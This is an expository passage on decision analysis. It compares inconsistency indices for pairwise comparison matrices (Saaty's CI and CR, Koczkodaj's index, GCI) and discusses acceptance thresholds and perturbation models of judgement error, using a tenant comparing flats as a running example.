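People almost never give perfectly consistent answers. With four options, Saaty's scale allows 24,137,569 matrices, and according to *Size independence of consistency index for pairwise comparison matrices* only 343 are consistent. An analyst therefore needs a way to tell a slightly inconsistent matrix from one that is too inconsistent to use. An inconsistency index helps by assigning each matrix a number, which is larger when the matrix is more inconsistent. Kendall and Smith proposed the first such index in 1940, and Brunelli's survey describes 16 later ones. Most of the debate concerns Saaty's index, an alternative proposed by Waldemar Koczkodaj, and an index used with the geometric mean method.

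### Three indices

Saaty's consistency index measures how far the principal eigenvalue λ exceeds the number of options n:

CI = (λ − n)/(n − 1).

For the tenant's answers of 2, 3 and 4, λ is 3.018, so CI is 0.009. If the tenant instead prefers flat 3 to flat 1 by a factor of five, λ rises to 4.429 and CI to 0.71. CI also equals half the average of y + 1/y − 2 over all pairs, where y is a judged ratio divided by the fitted one.

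A CI of 0.009 is hard to interpret on its own, so Saaty compared a matrix's CI with the CI of random answers. The random index is the average CI of many matrices with entries drawn at random from the scale. It is 0.58 for three options, 0.90 for four, 1.12 for five and 1.49 for ten. Dividing CI by the random index gives the consistency ratio, CR, and Saaty's rule accepts a matrix if CR is at most 0.1. The tenant's original answers have a CR of 0.016, so they pass. The cyclic answers have a CR of 1.23, so they are less consistent than random answers are on average.

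Koczkodaj's index, K, compares direct and indirect answers in each triad. Dividing the indirect answer by the direct one gives t = a_ij × a_jk / a_ik. A triad's score is 1 minus the smaller of t and 1/t, and K is the highest triad score in the matrix, which is always below 1. The tenant's original answers have t = 6/4, so K is 1 − 4/6 = 1/3. The cyclic answers have t = 30, so K is 1 − 1/30, or about 0.97.

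The geometric consistency index, GCI, adds up the squared misfits that the geometric mean method minimises and divides the sum by (n−1)(n−2)/2. This divisor is the number of comparisons minus the n−1 utilities adjusted to fit them, so statisticians can read GCI as an estimate of noise. With three options, GCI is (ln t)²/3.

| Tenant's answer for flats 1 and 3 | CI | CR | K | GCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
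| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.33 | 0.055 |
| 1/5 | 0.71 | 1.23 | 0.97 | 3.86 |

With three options, all these indices depend only on t and always rank matrices in the same order. Bozóki and Rapcsák (2008), in *On Saaty's and Koczkodaj's inconsistencies of pairwise comparison matrices*, derived the exact relation between CR and K. A CR of 0.1 corresponds to a K of about 0.64, or to direct and indirect answers that differ by a factor of about 2.8. This limit is lenient, since after answering 2 and 3 the tenant could give any whole number from 3 to 9 as the last answer and still pass.

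### Averages and worst cases

With more options, the indices can disagree about which of two matrices is more inconsistent. Suppose Ann and Ben each compare five flats. Ann ranks the flats and judges each one twice as good as every flat below it. All ten of her triads are off by a factor of two, because her other two answers in each triad imply that the best flat is four times as good as the worst, but she says it is twice as good. Ben is consistent except for one answer, which is three times too high. That answer puts three of his triads off by a factor of three, and the other seven are consistent.

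| | K | CI | CR | GCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.50 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.160 |
| Ben | 0.67 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.121 |

Ben is more inconsistent according to K, because his worst triad is worse than any of Ann's, but Ann is more inconsistent according to CI and GCI, because her errors are spread throughout her matrix. GCI is exactly one-third of the average of (ln t)² over all triads, so Ben's seven perfect triads lower his GCI.

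Which verdict is more useful depends on what the analyst wants to do next. Koczkodaj and Szwarc (2013), in *On Axiomatization of Inconsistency Indicators for Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that taking the worst triad shows where the inconsistency is. That helps if the analyst wants to ask Ben to reconsider an answer, but an average is more useful for judging how far to trust the weights as a whole. A maximum also tends to rise with the number of options, since ten options make 120 triads and the worst of them is likely to be bad even if the person is careful.

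In practice, the choice of index often matters less than the example suggests. When Brunelli applied the surveyed indices to randomly perturbed matrices with six options, a core group of indices ranked the matrices in nearly the same order, though some indices were outliers. The survey suggests that a prudent analyst might use two dissimilar indices.

### What an index should satisfy

Koczkodaj and Szwarc proposed axioms to determine which indices are acceptable. An index for a triad should be zero if the triad is consistent, always stay below 1, and not fall when the triad gets worse. They also thought it reasonable to expect that worsening a triad "cannot make the entire matrix more consistent".

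A counterexample of Brunelli's shows that this last expectation is wrong. Pant, Kumar and Mazurek (2024), in *An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties*, explain that each comparison belongs to n−2 triads, so changing it can make one triad less consistent and the others more consistent. Suppose someone with five options judges option 1 twice as good as option 5. Comparing them indirectly through option 2 also gives 2, but going through option 3 or option 4 gives 8. Changing the direct judgement to 8 makes one triad inconsistent and two consistent, so the matrix as a whole is arguably more consistent.

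Brunelli (2015), in *Studying a set of properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, works with properties of whole matrices instead. Five of them come from earlier work with Michele Fedrizzi, and the sixth is new:

1. All consistent matrices have the same value, and no inconsistent matrix has it.
2. Renumbering the options does not change the index.
3. Raising every answer to the same power, greater than 1, does not lower the index.
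4. If one answer in a consistent matrix moves away from its consistent value, the index does not fall as the answer moves further.
5. The index is continuous, so it does not jump when an answer changes slightly.
6. Reversing every preference does not change the index.

CI, GCI and K satisfy all six, but several published indices do not. The harmonic consistency index, the cosine consistency index, an index by Golden and Wang, and Salo and Hämäläinen's ambiguity index all fail the third. The ambiguity index is based on the range of values that direct and indirect answers give for each pair, and analysts have used it in decisions about energy production and traffic. Brunelli tests it on the answers 2, 2 and 8. Squaring them to 4, 4 and 64 gives an index of 0.108. Cubing them to 8, 8 and 512 lowers the index to 0.068, even though the direct answer is now eight times the indirect one instead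 of four times. This happens because the index has a denominator that shrinks the ranges when the numbers are large. Removing the denominator solves the problem.

Barzilai's relative error index, which divides the sum of the squared logarithmic misfits by the sum of the squared logarithms of the answers, fails the fourth and fifth properties. Brunelli shows that it, too, satisfies all six without its denominator, but the denominator keeps the index the same whatever power relates people's answers to the true ratios. CI and GCI do change with that power. If the tenant's answers were 4, 9 and 16 instead of 2, 3 and 4, both would be about four times as high. They therefore make people who like large numbers look less consistent than people who express the same preferences with smaller ones.

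Neither set of axioms resolves the dispute between Ann and Ben. K and the averages both satisfy Brunelli's list. Csató has found six axioms that only Koczkodaj's ranking of matrices satisfies, but someone who prefers averages will reject one of them.

### Do the numbers mean more than an order?

The tenant's cyclic answers are more inconsistent than the original ones on all three indices, but the ratio is about 3 for K, 70 for GCI and 78 for CI. Brunelli and Corrente (2025), in *Do Inconsistency Indices Measure Inconsistency of Preferences?*, argue that none of these ratios means anything yet. The axioms concern only how an index orders matrices. Squaring an index preserves that order but changes all the differences between its values, just as squaring the young doctor's ratings of cities did.

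Their remedy comes from the theory of measurable value functions. An index is measurable if equal increases in it correspond to increases in inconsistency that a person regards as equal. Until someone shows that CR is measurable, a CR of 0.1 means only that a matrix is less inconsistent than the average random one, not that it is a tenth as inconsistent.

Most indices add up a contribution from each pair or triad, so Brunelli and Corrente propose testing the contributions by asking a person to judge them. Suppose the weights imply that two options are equally good, so that an answer of 1 is perfectly consistent and an answer of 4 is not. The analyst asks the person which answer is halfway between these two in inconsistency. The halfway point is about 2.67 under GCI and about 2.76 under CI. Brunelli and Corrente then choose the curve that best fits the person's reply from a family that includes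 both indices. A reply of 49/16, or about 3.06, fits one of the curves exactly. A reply of 9/4 fits none of them exactly, and the closest curve is GCI's.

Both replies are invented, so the paper provides a test but does not show which indices would pass it. It does conclude, from the mathematics alone, that adding up contributions makes sense only if the importance of one triad does not depend on how consistent the others are. K violates this condition, because making a triad less consistent does not change K unless that triad becomes the worst one. Brunelli and Corrente do not consider this a defect in itself, since some people may think about inconsistency that way. They also show that an unbounded measurable index is no longer measurable once it is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as Koczkodaj and others recommend for all indices.

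Despite this argument, the 0.1 rule can still serve as a pass mark if the index puts matrices in the right order. But the argument undermines the natural reading of 0.1, that a matrix may have up to 10% of the inconsistency of random answers. Even a measurable index would record how inconsistent the answers seem to someone, which may be a poor guide to how far the weights are from the truth.

### Where the 0.1 rule comes from

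Saaty originally proposed accepting a matrix if CI was at most 0.1. A given CI might mean different things for matrices of different sizes, so he later divided CI by the random index to get CR, but kept the threshold of 0.1. According to *Size independence of consistency index for pairwise comparison matrices*, the original threshold had no theoretical basis. Still, Bozóki, Fülöp and Poesz (2015), in *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold*, note that in 35 years of applications, only CR had gained a generally accepted threshold.

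Ann's answers show why the division helps. If she applies the same pattern to three, four and five flats, every triad is still off by a factor of two, but CI rises from 0.027 to 0.040 to 0.049. CR barely changes, going from 0.046 to 0.045 to 0.043. *Size independence of consistency index for pairwise comparison matrices* proposes a stricter test, that an index should equal its average over the smaller matrices formed by removing each option in turn. Any plain average over triads passes, including GCI. CI fails, since removing any of Ann's five flats reduces it from 0.049 to 0.040. None of this justifies a threshold of 0.1 rather than 0.05 or 0.2.

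### Are random answers the right benchmark?

Bose (2025), in *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning*, argues that random matrices are a poor benchmark for people's inconsistency because people do not compare options at random. Bose instead simulates "logical" matrices. Each starts as a consistent matrix, and every ratio above 1 is then replaced by one of the five nearest whole numbers on Saaty's scale, chosen at random. In simulations of 20,000 matrices for each size from 4 to 12 options, the share with an acceptable CR fell from 28% for four options to 7% for seven and 0.3% for twelve.

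Bose concludes that the rule is too strict, especially for large matrices. But the simulated people are very imprecise. Someone who considers two options practically equal, with a true ratio of 1.02, is as likely to answer 5 as 1. The decline in the pass rate with size also has a simpler explanation than a bias in the rule. CR averages over more comparisons in a larger matrix, so its values cluster more tightly around the typical value. If that value is above 0.1 for these simulated people, fewer matrices will pass by luck as size increases.

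Bose instead counts preference reversals. A reversal occurs when the weights from the whole matrix put one option ahead of another, but the weights from a triad containing both reverse that order. In one example with six options, a matrix with a CR of 0.09 has 13 reversals out of a possible 60, while another with a CR just above 0.1 has only 4. Under the 0.1 cutoff, the analyst would accept the matrix with more reversals. This is a fair criticism of the cutoff if the analyst mainly cares about the ranking.

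The reported accuracy is less convincing. Bose's classifier, which uses the share of reversals and the size of the largest one, agrees with the reference labels 97% of the time, against 50% for CR. But Bose produced those labels by applying a clustering algorithm to the same two quantities, so the result shows only that the classifier can reproduce the clusters. Testing whether it identifies trustworthy judgements would require comparing it with real people's answers about options whose true weights are known. Bose leaves tests on real matrices to future work.

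### Thresholds when comparisons are missing

The usual random index is also wrong for a matrix with gaps. Filling the gaps so as to minimise the largest eigenvalue makes the matrix look as consistent as possible, so the test is too easy to pass unless the random matrices also have gaps that are filled in the same way.

Ágoston and Csató had already computed random indices that depend on the number of missing comparisons. Their *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2026) shows that the index also depends on which comparisons are missing. Suppose someone compares four options in a ring, with a12 = 2, a23 = 4, a34 = 2 and a14 = 5. The first three answers imply that a14 should be 16, but the direct answer is 5. With the gaps filled, CI is 0.0284. If the analyst considers only the number of missing comparisons, which is two, the random index is 0.306, so CR is 0.093 and the matrix passes. The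 correct random index for a ring is 0.265, which raises CR to 0.107, so the matrix fails.

Ágoston and Csató could check every possible case because four answers on a 17-point scale give only 83,521 matrices. Using the correct random index changes the verdict on 1,156 of those with a ring. The effect shrinks as the number of options grows with the same number of missing comparisons, but it can be large when many comparisons are missing. For five options and five missing comparisons, the lowest random index is 24% below the highest.

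In their count, 16.3% of all possible rings pass the 10% rule even with the correct index, compared with 14.8% of matrices in which the two missing comparisons share an option. How well the rule protects against random answers therefore depends on which questions the analyst asks. About one in six people who answered a ring of four questions at random would pass, so passing is weak evidence that someone gave the questions any thought.

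Thresholds for incomplete matrices are useful while the person is still answering. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026) explains that CI cannot fall as answers come in, because the missing entries are filled with the values that make CI as low as possible. Software can therefore warn about a likely slip as soon as it happens. It should update the random index after each answer, because that index also rises.

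### The probability of passing by chance

An analyst could also choose a threshold by deciding how often random answers should pass. Rutka and Smarzewski (2026), in *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties*, derive formulas for this probability using Koczkodaj's index. In the simplest case, the three answers in a triad are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The probability that K is at most ε is then

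P = ε + ((1 − ε)/2) × ln(1 − ε).

For the tenant's original K of 1/3, this gives 0.20, so a fifth of such random triads would be at least as consistent as the tenant's. Rutka and Smarzewski also give formulas for a wider range of uniform values and for exponential and normal distributions. Simulations with ten million matrices per case agree with the formulas to within 0.0004.

Larger matrices are harder because triads that share a comparison are not independent. Rutka and Smarzewski avoid this by redefining the index to use only a subset of the triads, in which each comparison appears exactly once. For seven options, they keep 7 of the 35 triads. Such a subset exists only when the number of options, n, leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 6. In those cases, the probability for the whole matrix is P raised to the power n(n−1)/6. For other values of n, they derive upper bounds.

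The redefined index is a much weaker test than the original. A consistent matrix for seven options has six free answers, which determine the other 15. Making seven separate triads consistent leaves 14 answers free. Many inconsistent matrices therefore have an index of zero, which violates the first property on Brunelli's list. Renumbering the options can also change the result.

Rutka and Smarzewski set the threshold for a group of experts at the highest ε at which fewer than one of them would be expected to pass if all answered at random. For ten experts and three options, the simplest formula gives a threshold of about 0.18, which the tenant's original answers would fail. For ten experts and seven options, the threshold is about 0.86, which allows direct and indirect answers to differ by a factor of seven. Random answers rarely stay within even that limit on all seven triads at once, but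 an expert who contradicts herself by a factor of seven is hardly reliable. A threshold that screens out random answers can therefore be far too lenient for any other purpose.

The distribution of the simulated answers matters too. If all answers lie between 0 and 1, the simulated expert always prefers the later option on the list, so its preferences can never form a cycle. If the answers are uniform between 0 and 9, the expert prefers the earlier option eight times out of nine. In Saaty's random matrices, at least, either option in a pair is equally likely to be preferred.

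### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Suppose the tenant has misread the floor plan of flat 1 and thinks the flat is twice as good as it is. The answers are then 4, 3 and 12 instead of 2, 3 and 6. Every index is zero, yet the weight of flat 1 relative to the others is twice what it should be. An index can detect only errors that make the answers conflict with each other, and an error that changes every comparison with one option by the same factor leaves them consistent.

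Lowering the index does not necessarily improve the answers either. The tenant who answered 2, 3 and 4 could reduce the index to zero by changing the 4 to 6, the 3 to 2 or the 2 to 4/3, but if only one answer was wrong, at most one of these changes can be right. Researchers disagree about whether automatic procedures for reducing inconsistency make the results more reliable. Brunelli's survey cites studies on both sides and recommends involving the person who gave the answers. It also cites Linares and Temesi, who question whether consistent comparisons lead to more reliable decisions at all, though most of the literature treats high inconsistency as a warning sign. High inconsistency does not prove that someone made a mistake, since a cycle may reflect something real about their preferences.

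A low inconsistency index does not guarantee that the weights are efficient. Weights are inefficient if another set would fit at least one answer better and none worse. The title of Bozóki (2014), *Inefficient weights from pairwise comparison matrices with arbitrarily small inconsistency*, indicates that this can happen however small the inconsistency is.

Groups need particular care because combining their members' matrices can hide inconsistency. Analysts usually take the geometric mean of each entry, and the CI of the result can never exceed that of the most inconsistent member but can be far lower. Suppose one person prefers flat 1 to flat 2, flat 2 to flat 3 and flat 3 to flat 1, each by a factor of three, and another has exactly the opposite preferences. Each person's matrix has a K of 0.96. Their combined matrix consists entirely of ones, so it is perfectly consistent and rates the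 three flats as equally good, although neither person considers any two of them equal.

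## What follows if every comparison carries a random error?

An inconsistency index is easier to interpret if the analyst has a theory of what causes the inconsistency. The simplest theory is that the tenant has a definite set of weights but reports each ratio somewhat too high or too low, at random. A model that treats the observed comparisons as a consistent pattern plus a disturbance is called a perturbation model. It lets the analyst ask which weights best explain the answers and how likely the ranking is to be wrong.

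### The model

The basic model multiplies each true ratio by an error:

a_ij = (w_i/w_j) × ε_ij.

An error of 1.2 means that the answer is 20% too high, and an error of 1 means that it is exactly right. In log form, the error is added instead:

ln a_ij = u_i − u_j + ln ε_ij.

The usual assumptions are that the log errors are independent, average zero and all have the same variance σ². A typical answer is then off by a factor of about e^σ. In *The Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, a report for the US Air Force, Crawford and Williams (1985) also assumed that the log errors are normally distributed, which makes the errors themselves log-normal. They did so partly because of reciprocity. If the tenant overstates flat 1's advantage over flat 2 by a factor of 1.2, the entry for flat 2 over flat 1 is too low by the same factor, so ε and 1/ε should have the same distribution. A log-normal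 distribution with a median of 1 meets this condition. Each pair has only one error here, but models for people who answer in both directions allow two.

Crawford and Williams wanted an error model because they found Saaty's original case for the eigenvector incomplete. Saaty had argued that the eigenvector gives the right weights for a consistent matrix and changes continuously with the entries, so small errors in the answers cause only small errors in the weights. But the row sums of the matrix have both properties too, and so does any single column. An analyst choosing among these methods has to know which comes closest to the true weights, and that depends on the errors.

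### The most likely weights

The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability density of the observed answers if those weights are the true ones. With normal log errors, it is the product over all pairs of

(1/(σ√(2π))) × exp(−(ln a_ij − u_i + u_j)²/(2σ²)).

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the utilities affect the likelihood only through the sum of the squared misfits. For any σ, the likelihood is highest when this sum is lowest. The geometric mean method minimises this sum, so it gives the maximum likelihood estimate. Crawford and Williams add that the resulting utilities are unbiased and have the smallest variance of any unbiased estimates.

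The geometric mean can also be justified without assuming normal errors. Dijkstra (2011), in *On the extraction of weights from pairwise comparison matrices*, assumes only that replacing any of the errors by their reciprocals leaves the joint probability density unchanged, so the errors need not be independent or equally large. The product of the errors in each row then has a median of 1, and setting it equal to 1 gives the row's geometric mean as its estimated weight.

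Maximum likelihood estimates depend on the distribution of the errors. Dijkstra mentions the Laplace distribution, under which very large errors are more common than under a normal one. The maximum likelihood weights then minimise the sum of the absolute misfits instead of their squares, which suits a matrix where only a few answers are badly wrong.

### Estimating the size of the errors

The misfits can also be used to estimate how large the errors tend to be. When the tenant answers 2, 3 and 4, each misfit is 0.135 in size, so the squares add up to 0.055. Dividing by three, the number of comparisons, gives 0.018, the maximum likelihood estimate of σ². This estimate is too low on average, because the utilities were chosen to make the misfits as small as possible.

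To correct for this, Crawford and Williams divide by the number of degrees of freedom, (n−1)(n−2)/2. The geometric consistency index uses the same divisor, so it is an unbiased estimate of σ². The tenant's matrix has one degree of freedom, which puts σ² at about 0.055 and σ at about 0.23. A typical judgement is off by a factor of about 1.26.

Saaty's index measures nearly the same thing. Dijkstra shows that it averages about σ²/2 if the analyst calculates it from the true errors. Using the fitted weights instead reduces it by a factor of (n−2)/n, so for small errors

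σ² ≈ CI × 2n/(n−2).

For the tenant, this is 0.0091 × 6, or 0.055 again.

The formula also converts Saaty's rule that the consistency ratio should not exceed 0.1 into a limit on the typical size of errors. For three to ten options, a ratio of 0.1 corresponds to a typical error factor of about 1.8, so people can satisfy the rule even if their answers are typically wrong by up to 80%.

Dijkstra would be stricter, considering errors by a factor of more than 2 exceptional, based on experience at a company that regularly constructed comparison matrices. If 2.5% to 5% of answers are at least twice the true ratio, the typical error factor is between 1.4 and 1.5. This estimate is an informed guess, since Dijkstra knew of no studies that reported and analysed the distribution of people's errors.

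### Why the eigenvector gives almost the same weights

The perturbation model also explains why the eigenvector and geometric mean methods agree so closely when the errors are small. Saaty uses the fact that dividing the true weights out of the matrix leaves a matrix of errors with the same eigenvalue λ. Write the eigenvector weight of option i as w_i(1 + z_i), where the z_i are small and sum to zero. Substituting this into the eigenvector equation and dropping products of small terms gives

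n z_i + (λ − n) = ln ε_i1 + … + ln ε_in.

Adding these equations over all the options shows that λ − n is zero to a first approximation, because the log errors cancel in pairs (ln ε_ji = −ln ε_ij) and the z_i sum to zero. To the same approximation, z_i is the average log error in row i. The geometric mean method multiplies w_i by e raised to that average, which is almost 1 + z_i when the average is small. The two methods therefore differ only in terms that involve squares and products of errors. The excess of λ over n also consists of such terms, which is why Saaty's index measures a variance.

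In the earlier example, where every pair tied except options 1 and 4, which had an entry of 8, the eigenvector and geometric mean weights for option 1 differed by 3.4 percentage points. With an entry of 2 they differ by 0.3 points, and with an entry of 1.2 by less than 0.02 points. For careful judgements, an analyst can therefore use the standard errors of the geometric mean weights for the eigenvector weights too.

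### How likely is the ranking to be wrong?

Benítez, Carpitella and colleagues, in *Management of uncertain pairwise comparisons in AHP through probabilistic concepts*, derive how errors in the answers carry over to the weights. Each utility is the average of n log answers, and one of these compares the option with itself and has no error. With independent errors of equal variance, the variance of each utility is therefore (n−1)σ²/n². The covariance of two utilities is −σ²/n², because an error in the comparison between two options raises one utility and lowers the other. The variance of the gap between them is

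2(n−1)σ²/n² + 2σ²/n² = 2σ²/n.

For the tenant, the variance of each gap is 0.037, so the standard error is 0.19. The gap between flats 1 and 2 is 0.56, or about 2.9 standard errors. If σ were known to be 0.23, the chance that flat 2 is really better would be about 0.2% under a normal distribution.

But the analyst has estimated σ from one discrepancy, which may be small by chance. About 44% of the time, a person whose typical error factor is 1.5 would give three answers at least as consistent as the tenant's. Student's t distribution allows for this uncertainty, and with one degree of freedom it has very thick tails.

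| Flats compared | Ratio of weights | Gap in standard errors | Chance of reversed order, normal | Chance of reversed order, t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.75 | 2.9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 2 and 3 | 2.62 | 5.0 | below 0.001% | 6% |
| 1 and 3 | 4.58 | 8.0 | below 0.001% | 4% |

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of flat 1 to flat 2 is even less reassuring, running from about 0.15 to 20. If the analyst instead uses Dijkstra's guess about the size of people's errors, the chance that flat 2 is better than flat 1 is between 3% and 5%. The result therefore depends heavily on how much the analyst knows about σ before seeing the answers.

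Comparing more options helps because it lowers the standard error of each gap and raises the number of degrees of freedom. Suppose the tenant had compared five flats with the same estimated σ and the same gap between flats 1 and 2. The standard error would be 0.15, with six degrees of freedom, and the t distribution would give a chance of reversal of about 0.5%.

The 10% figure means that if the tenant valued flats 1 and 2 equally, random errors would produce a gap of at least 2.9 estimated standard errors in flat 1's favour about 10% of the time. To treat it as the probability that flat 2 is really better, the analyst must also assume that nothing was known beforehand about the utilities or σ. Even then, it covers only the chance that random errors have reversed the order of the tenant's present preferences, not the chance that the tenant has misunderstood something about the flats or will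 feel differently after moving in.

The calculation can underestimate the errors when the answers are perfectly consistent. If the tenant had answered 6 instead of 4, the estimated σ and the estimated chance of a reversed order would both be zero. But three answers with sizeable errors can be consistent by accident, and someone who works out the third answer from the first two will always be consistent.

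### Asking people how sure they are

An analyst can ask people how uncertain they are instead of estimating σ from the misfits. In an example from Benítez and colleagues, an expert thinks option 1 is between 3 and 4 times as good as option 2 and between 4 and 5 times as good as option 3, and is certain that option 2 is twice as good as option 3. The analyst shows the expert random draws from a log-normal distribution. With a log standard deviation of 0.5, some draws fall outside the range the expert considers possible, so the analyst keeps reducing the standard deviation until the expert accepts 0.05.

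On these figures, option 1 is almost certainly more than twice as good as option 2. But the expert's answers suggest that 0.05 is far too low. The midpoints of the two ranges on a log scale are 3.46 and 4.47. Comparing options 1 and 3 through option 2 implies that option 1 is 6.9 times as good as option 3, which is 1.55 times the direct answer. If the stated uncertainty were right, this discrepancy would be about six standard deviations from zero. Estimating σ from the misfits gives 0.25, five times the value the expert accepted. With this estimate and a t distribution, the chance that option 1 is less than twice as good as option 2 rises from practically zero to about 15%.

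The expert may be reporting how precise each judgement feels on its own rather than how well the judgements fit together. An analyst who asks for ranges should therefore check them against the inconsistencies among the judgements before calculating any probabilities.

### Using options with known weights

Sometimes an analyst already knows the weights of a few options. Kułakowski, Pustelnik and Szybowski (2026), in *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values*, hold these weights fixed and estimate the others by linear regression, with the log answers as observations and the unknown utilities as coefficients. With r comparisons and k unknown weights, the regression has r − k degrees of freedom. The method also works with missing comparisons, as long as a chain of comparisons links every option of unknown weight to one of known weight.

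Their example has seven options. Options 3, 5 and 7 have known weights of 3, 5 and 7, and an expert makes 11 comparisons involving the other four. This leaves seven degrees of freedom, compared with five if all the weights were unknown. The estimate of σ is 0.55, so a typical answer is off by a factor of 1.7. The estimated weights of options 1, 2, 4 and 6 are 0.68, 2.44, 3.78 and 4.69, but they are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for option 6 runs from 2.4 to 9.3.

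Even with errors this large, some of the ranking is secure. Option 2 is better than option 1 with a probability of 99.5%, but the probability that option 5 is better than option 6 is only 58%, because their weights of 5 and 4.69 are so close. Kułakowski and colleagues point out that a consistency ratio cannot show this difference. The order of two options can be clear in a very inconsistent matrix if they are far apart, and may be in doubt in a nearly consistent one if they are similar. An analyst who mainly wants to know whether the top option is the best should therefore look at these probabilities as well as the ratio.

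The order of several options is less certain than the order of each pair. Option 4 beats option 2 with probability 86.5% and option 2 beats option 1 with probability 99.5%, but the probability that both are true is 85.9%. With many options, an analyst could be fairly sure of every pair and still have little confidence in the complete ranking.

Kułakowski and colleagues suggest declaring a tie when the probability of the estimated order is below some threshold. With a threshold of 75%, options 5 and 6 tie, and so do options 2 and 3. Option 4 also falls just short of the threshold against option 6, but it stays out of their group because the probability that it ranks below option 5 is high enough. The method then gives tied options their average weight. Averaging makes little sense for options 3 and 5, whose weights were supposed to be known, so it seems better to report the ties without changing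 the weights.

The method can also pool the answers of several experts. If some are more erratic than others, it weights each expert's answers by 1/σ², with a separate σ for each expert. Experts who contradict themselves less therefore get more influence, even if they know less. An expert whose answers are consistent but wrong would count for more than one who is right on average but careless.

### What simulations show

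Researchers can't observe anyone's true weights, so they often test methods on simulated people. They choose weights, form the consistent matrix, multiply each entry above the diagonal by a random error, and fill in the reciprocals below it. They then compare each method's estimated weights with the original ones.

Crawford and Williams simulated comparisons with true weights proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on. They drew errors from a log-normal distribution and, for contrast, from the ratio of two uniform random numbers. They measured accuracy by the squared errors in the weights and in their logarithms. The geometric mean came closer to the true weights than the eigenvector did on both measures, and it preserved the order of the options at least as well.

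The geometric mean was certain to win one of these comparisons, because it is the best unbiased method for log-normal errors when accuracy is measured in logarithms. Its success with the other error distribution and the other measure is better evidence in its favor. But all the simulated errors were independent, so we can learn little from the results about people whose errors depend on one another.

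Starczewski (2016), in *Relationship between priority ratios disturbances and priority estimation errors*, used simulations to study whether the shape of the error distribution affects the accuracy of the estimated weights. The simulations used four, five and six options, with errors drawn from gamma, log-normal, truncated normal and uniform distributions that had an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Starczewski then calculated the geometric mean weights and their average relative error.

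For five options, the median relative error was about 7% when the standard deviation was 0.1 and about 10% when it was 0.2. The results for the four distributions differed by less than one percentage point. Starczewski concludes that the size of the errors matters much more than the shape of their distribution, and that debates about the shape are therefore useless. Under the perturbation model, the shape should matter little when errors are small, because the error in each utility is an average of several log errors. The variance of that average depends only on the variances of the log errors, and averaging brings its distribution closer to normal.

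However, the conclusion is too strong for extreme cases. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean relative error ranged from 18% for gamma errors to 52% for log-normal errors. The worst log-normal case had a mean relative error of more than 12,000%.

Random errors this small can't cause such failures by themselves. The formula for the variance of the utilities implies a typical relative error of only 3% to 5%, which is also below the median that Starczewski found. The failures probably occur because Starczewski drew true weights without limiting their ratios, then rounded the ratios to Saaty's scale. If one option is 500 times as good as another, an answer of 9 is far too low. Starczewski suspects that the results would change with another scale or none. The simulations therefore suggest that the answer scale can cause more error than the choice between a gamma and a log-normal distribution.

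### When errors are not independent

The probabilities above depend most on the assumption that the errors are independent. People usually answer the questions one after another, and they may remember their earlier answers. An earlier number can pull a later judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

Suppose the tenant's own impression is that flat 1 is 2.67 times as good as flat 3. The tenant notices that the earlier answers of 2 and 3 imply 6, and compromises on 4, which is halfway between 2.67 and 6 on a log scale. The compromise halves the discrepancy and so divides the estimate of σ² by four. Without it, the estimated error factor would have been 1.60 instead of 1.26. The analyst would therefore overestimate the tenant's precision, and every standard error would be half its correct size.

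An analyst can make anchoring less likely by asking the questions in random order, with other tasks in between. Telling people about their inconsistencies as they go makes anchoring more likely. It may help them catch slips, but the remaining inconsistencies no longer show how accurate their unaided judgements are.

Errors can also be related because they come from the same option, as when the tenant misreads the floor plan of flat 1. Such an error leaves the answers consistent, so it adds nothing to the estimate of σ, and it doesn't average out however many other flats the tenant compares with flat 1. The formula 2σ²/n covers only errors that make answers conflict, so it is a lower limit on the uncertainty about a gap when people also make errors of this kind.

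Some of the mathematics does not require independent errors. Benítez and colleagues give general formulas for the variances that include the covariances between answers, and Magnot's *On random pairwise comparisons matrices and their geometry* (2023) treats the whole matrix as a single random object. But an analyst with one matrix cannot estimate all those covariances, because there are more of them than answers. Repeating the questions on several occasions would provide some of the missing information.

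### Unequal errors and the limits of the scale

Equal variance is also doubtful. The tenant may know flats 1 and 2 well but have seen flat 3 only in photographs. An analyst who knows the error variances can divide each squared misfit by the variance for that comparison. Suppose the log error in comparing flats 1 and 3 has twice the standard deviation of the others, and so four times the variance. That answer should then absorb two-thirds of the discrepancy instead of one-third. The ratios of the weights become 1.87, 2.80 and 5.24, compared with 1.75, 2.62 and 4.58 under equal variances, and the weights are no longer the geometric means of the rows. However, three answers contain only one discrepancy, so the analyst can't tell from them which is the least reliable.

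The answer scale makes the errors unequal. On Saaty's scale, moving from 1 to 2 doubles the ratio, but moving from 8 to 9 raises it by 12.5%. Benítez and colleagues calculate that the logarithm of the answer has a variance of 0.120 when someone is torn between 1 and 2, but 0.003 when they are torn between 8 and 9. If people are uncertain by about one step wherever they are on the scale, their answers are therefore least precise for options that are nearly equal, where the ranking is most in doubt.

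The upper limit of 9 creates systematic errors. Suppose the true ratios are 3, 4 and 12, and the tenant judges them perfectly but has to answer 9 for the last. The fitted ratios are then 2.73, 3.63 and 9.91, all too low, and the estimated error factor is 1.18, although the tenant made no mistakes. Asking again would produce the same answers, so averaging them would not bring the weights closer to the truth.

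A log-normal distribution accounts for neither feature of the scale, since it allows any positive answer. *Categorical data analysis approach for ratio model of pairwise comparisons* (2001) instead treats the answers as categories, which describes the data more faithfully, and develops estimates and hypothesis tests on that basis. The analyst could also avoid much of the problem by letting people answer with any ratio.

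## What follows if only a few comparisons are wrong?

Random errors affect every answer a little. People also make isolated mistakes, such as misreading one question or typing 2 instead of 8, while answering the others accurately. An analyst who suspects such a mistake can look for it instead of averaging over all the answers.

### One wrong answer

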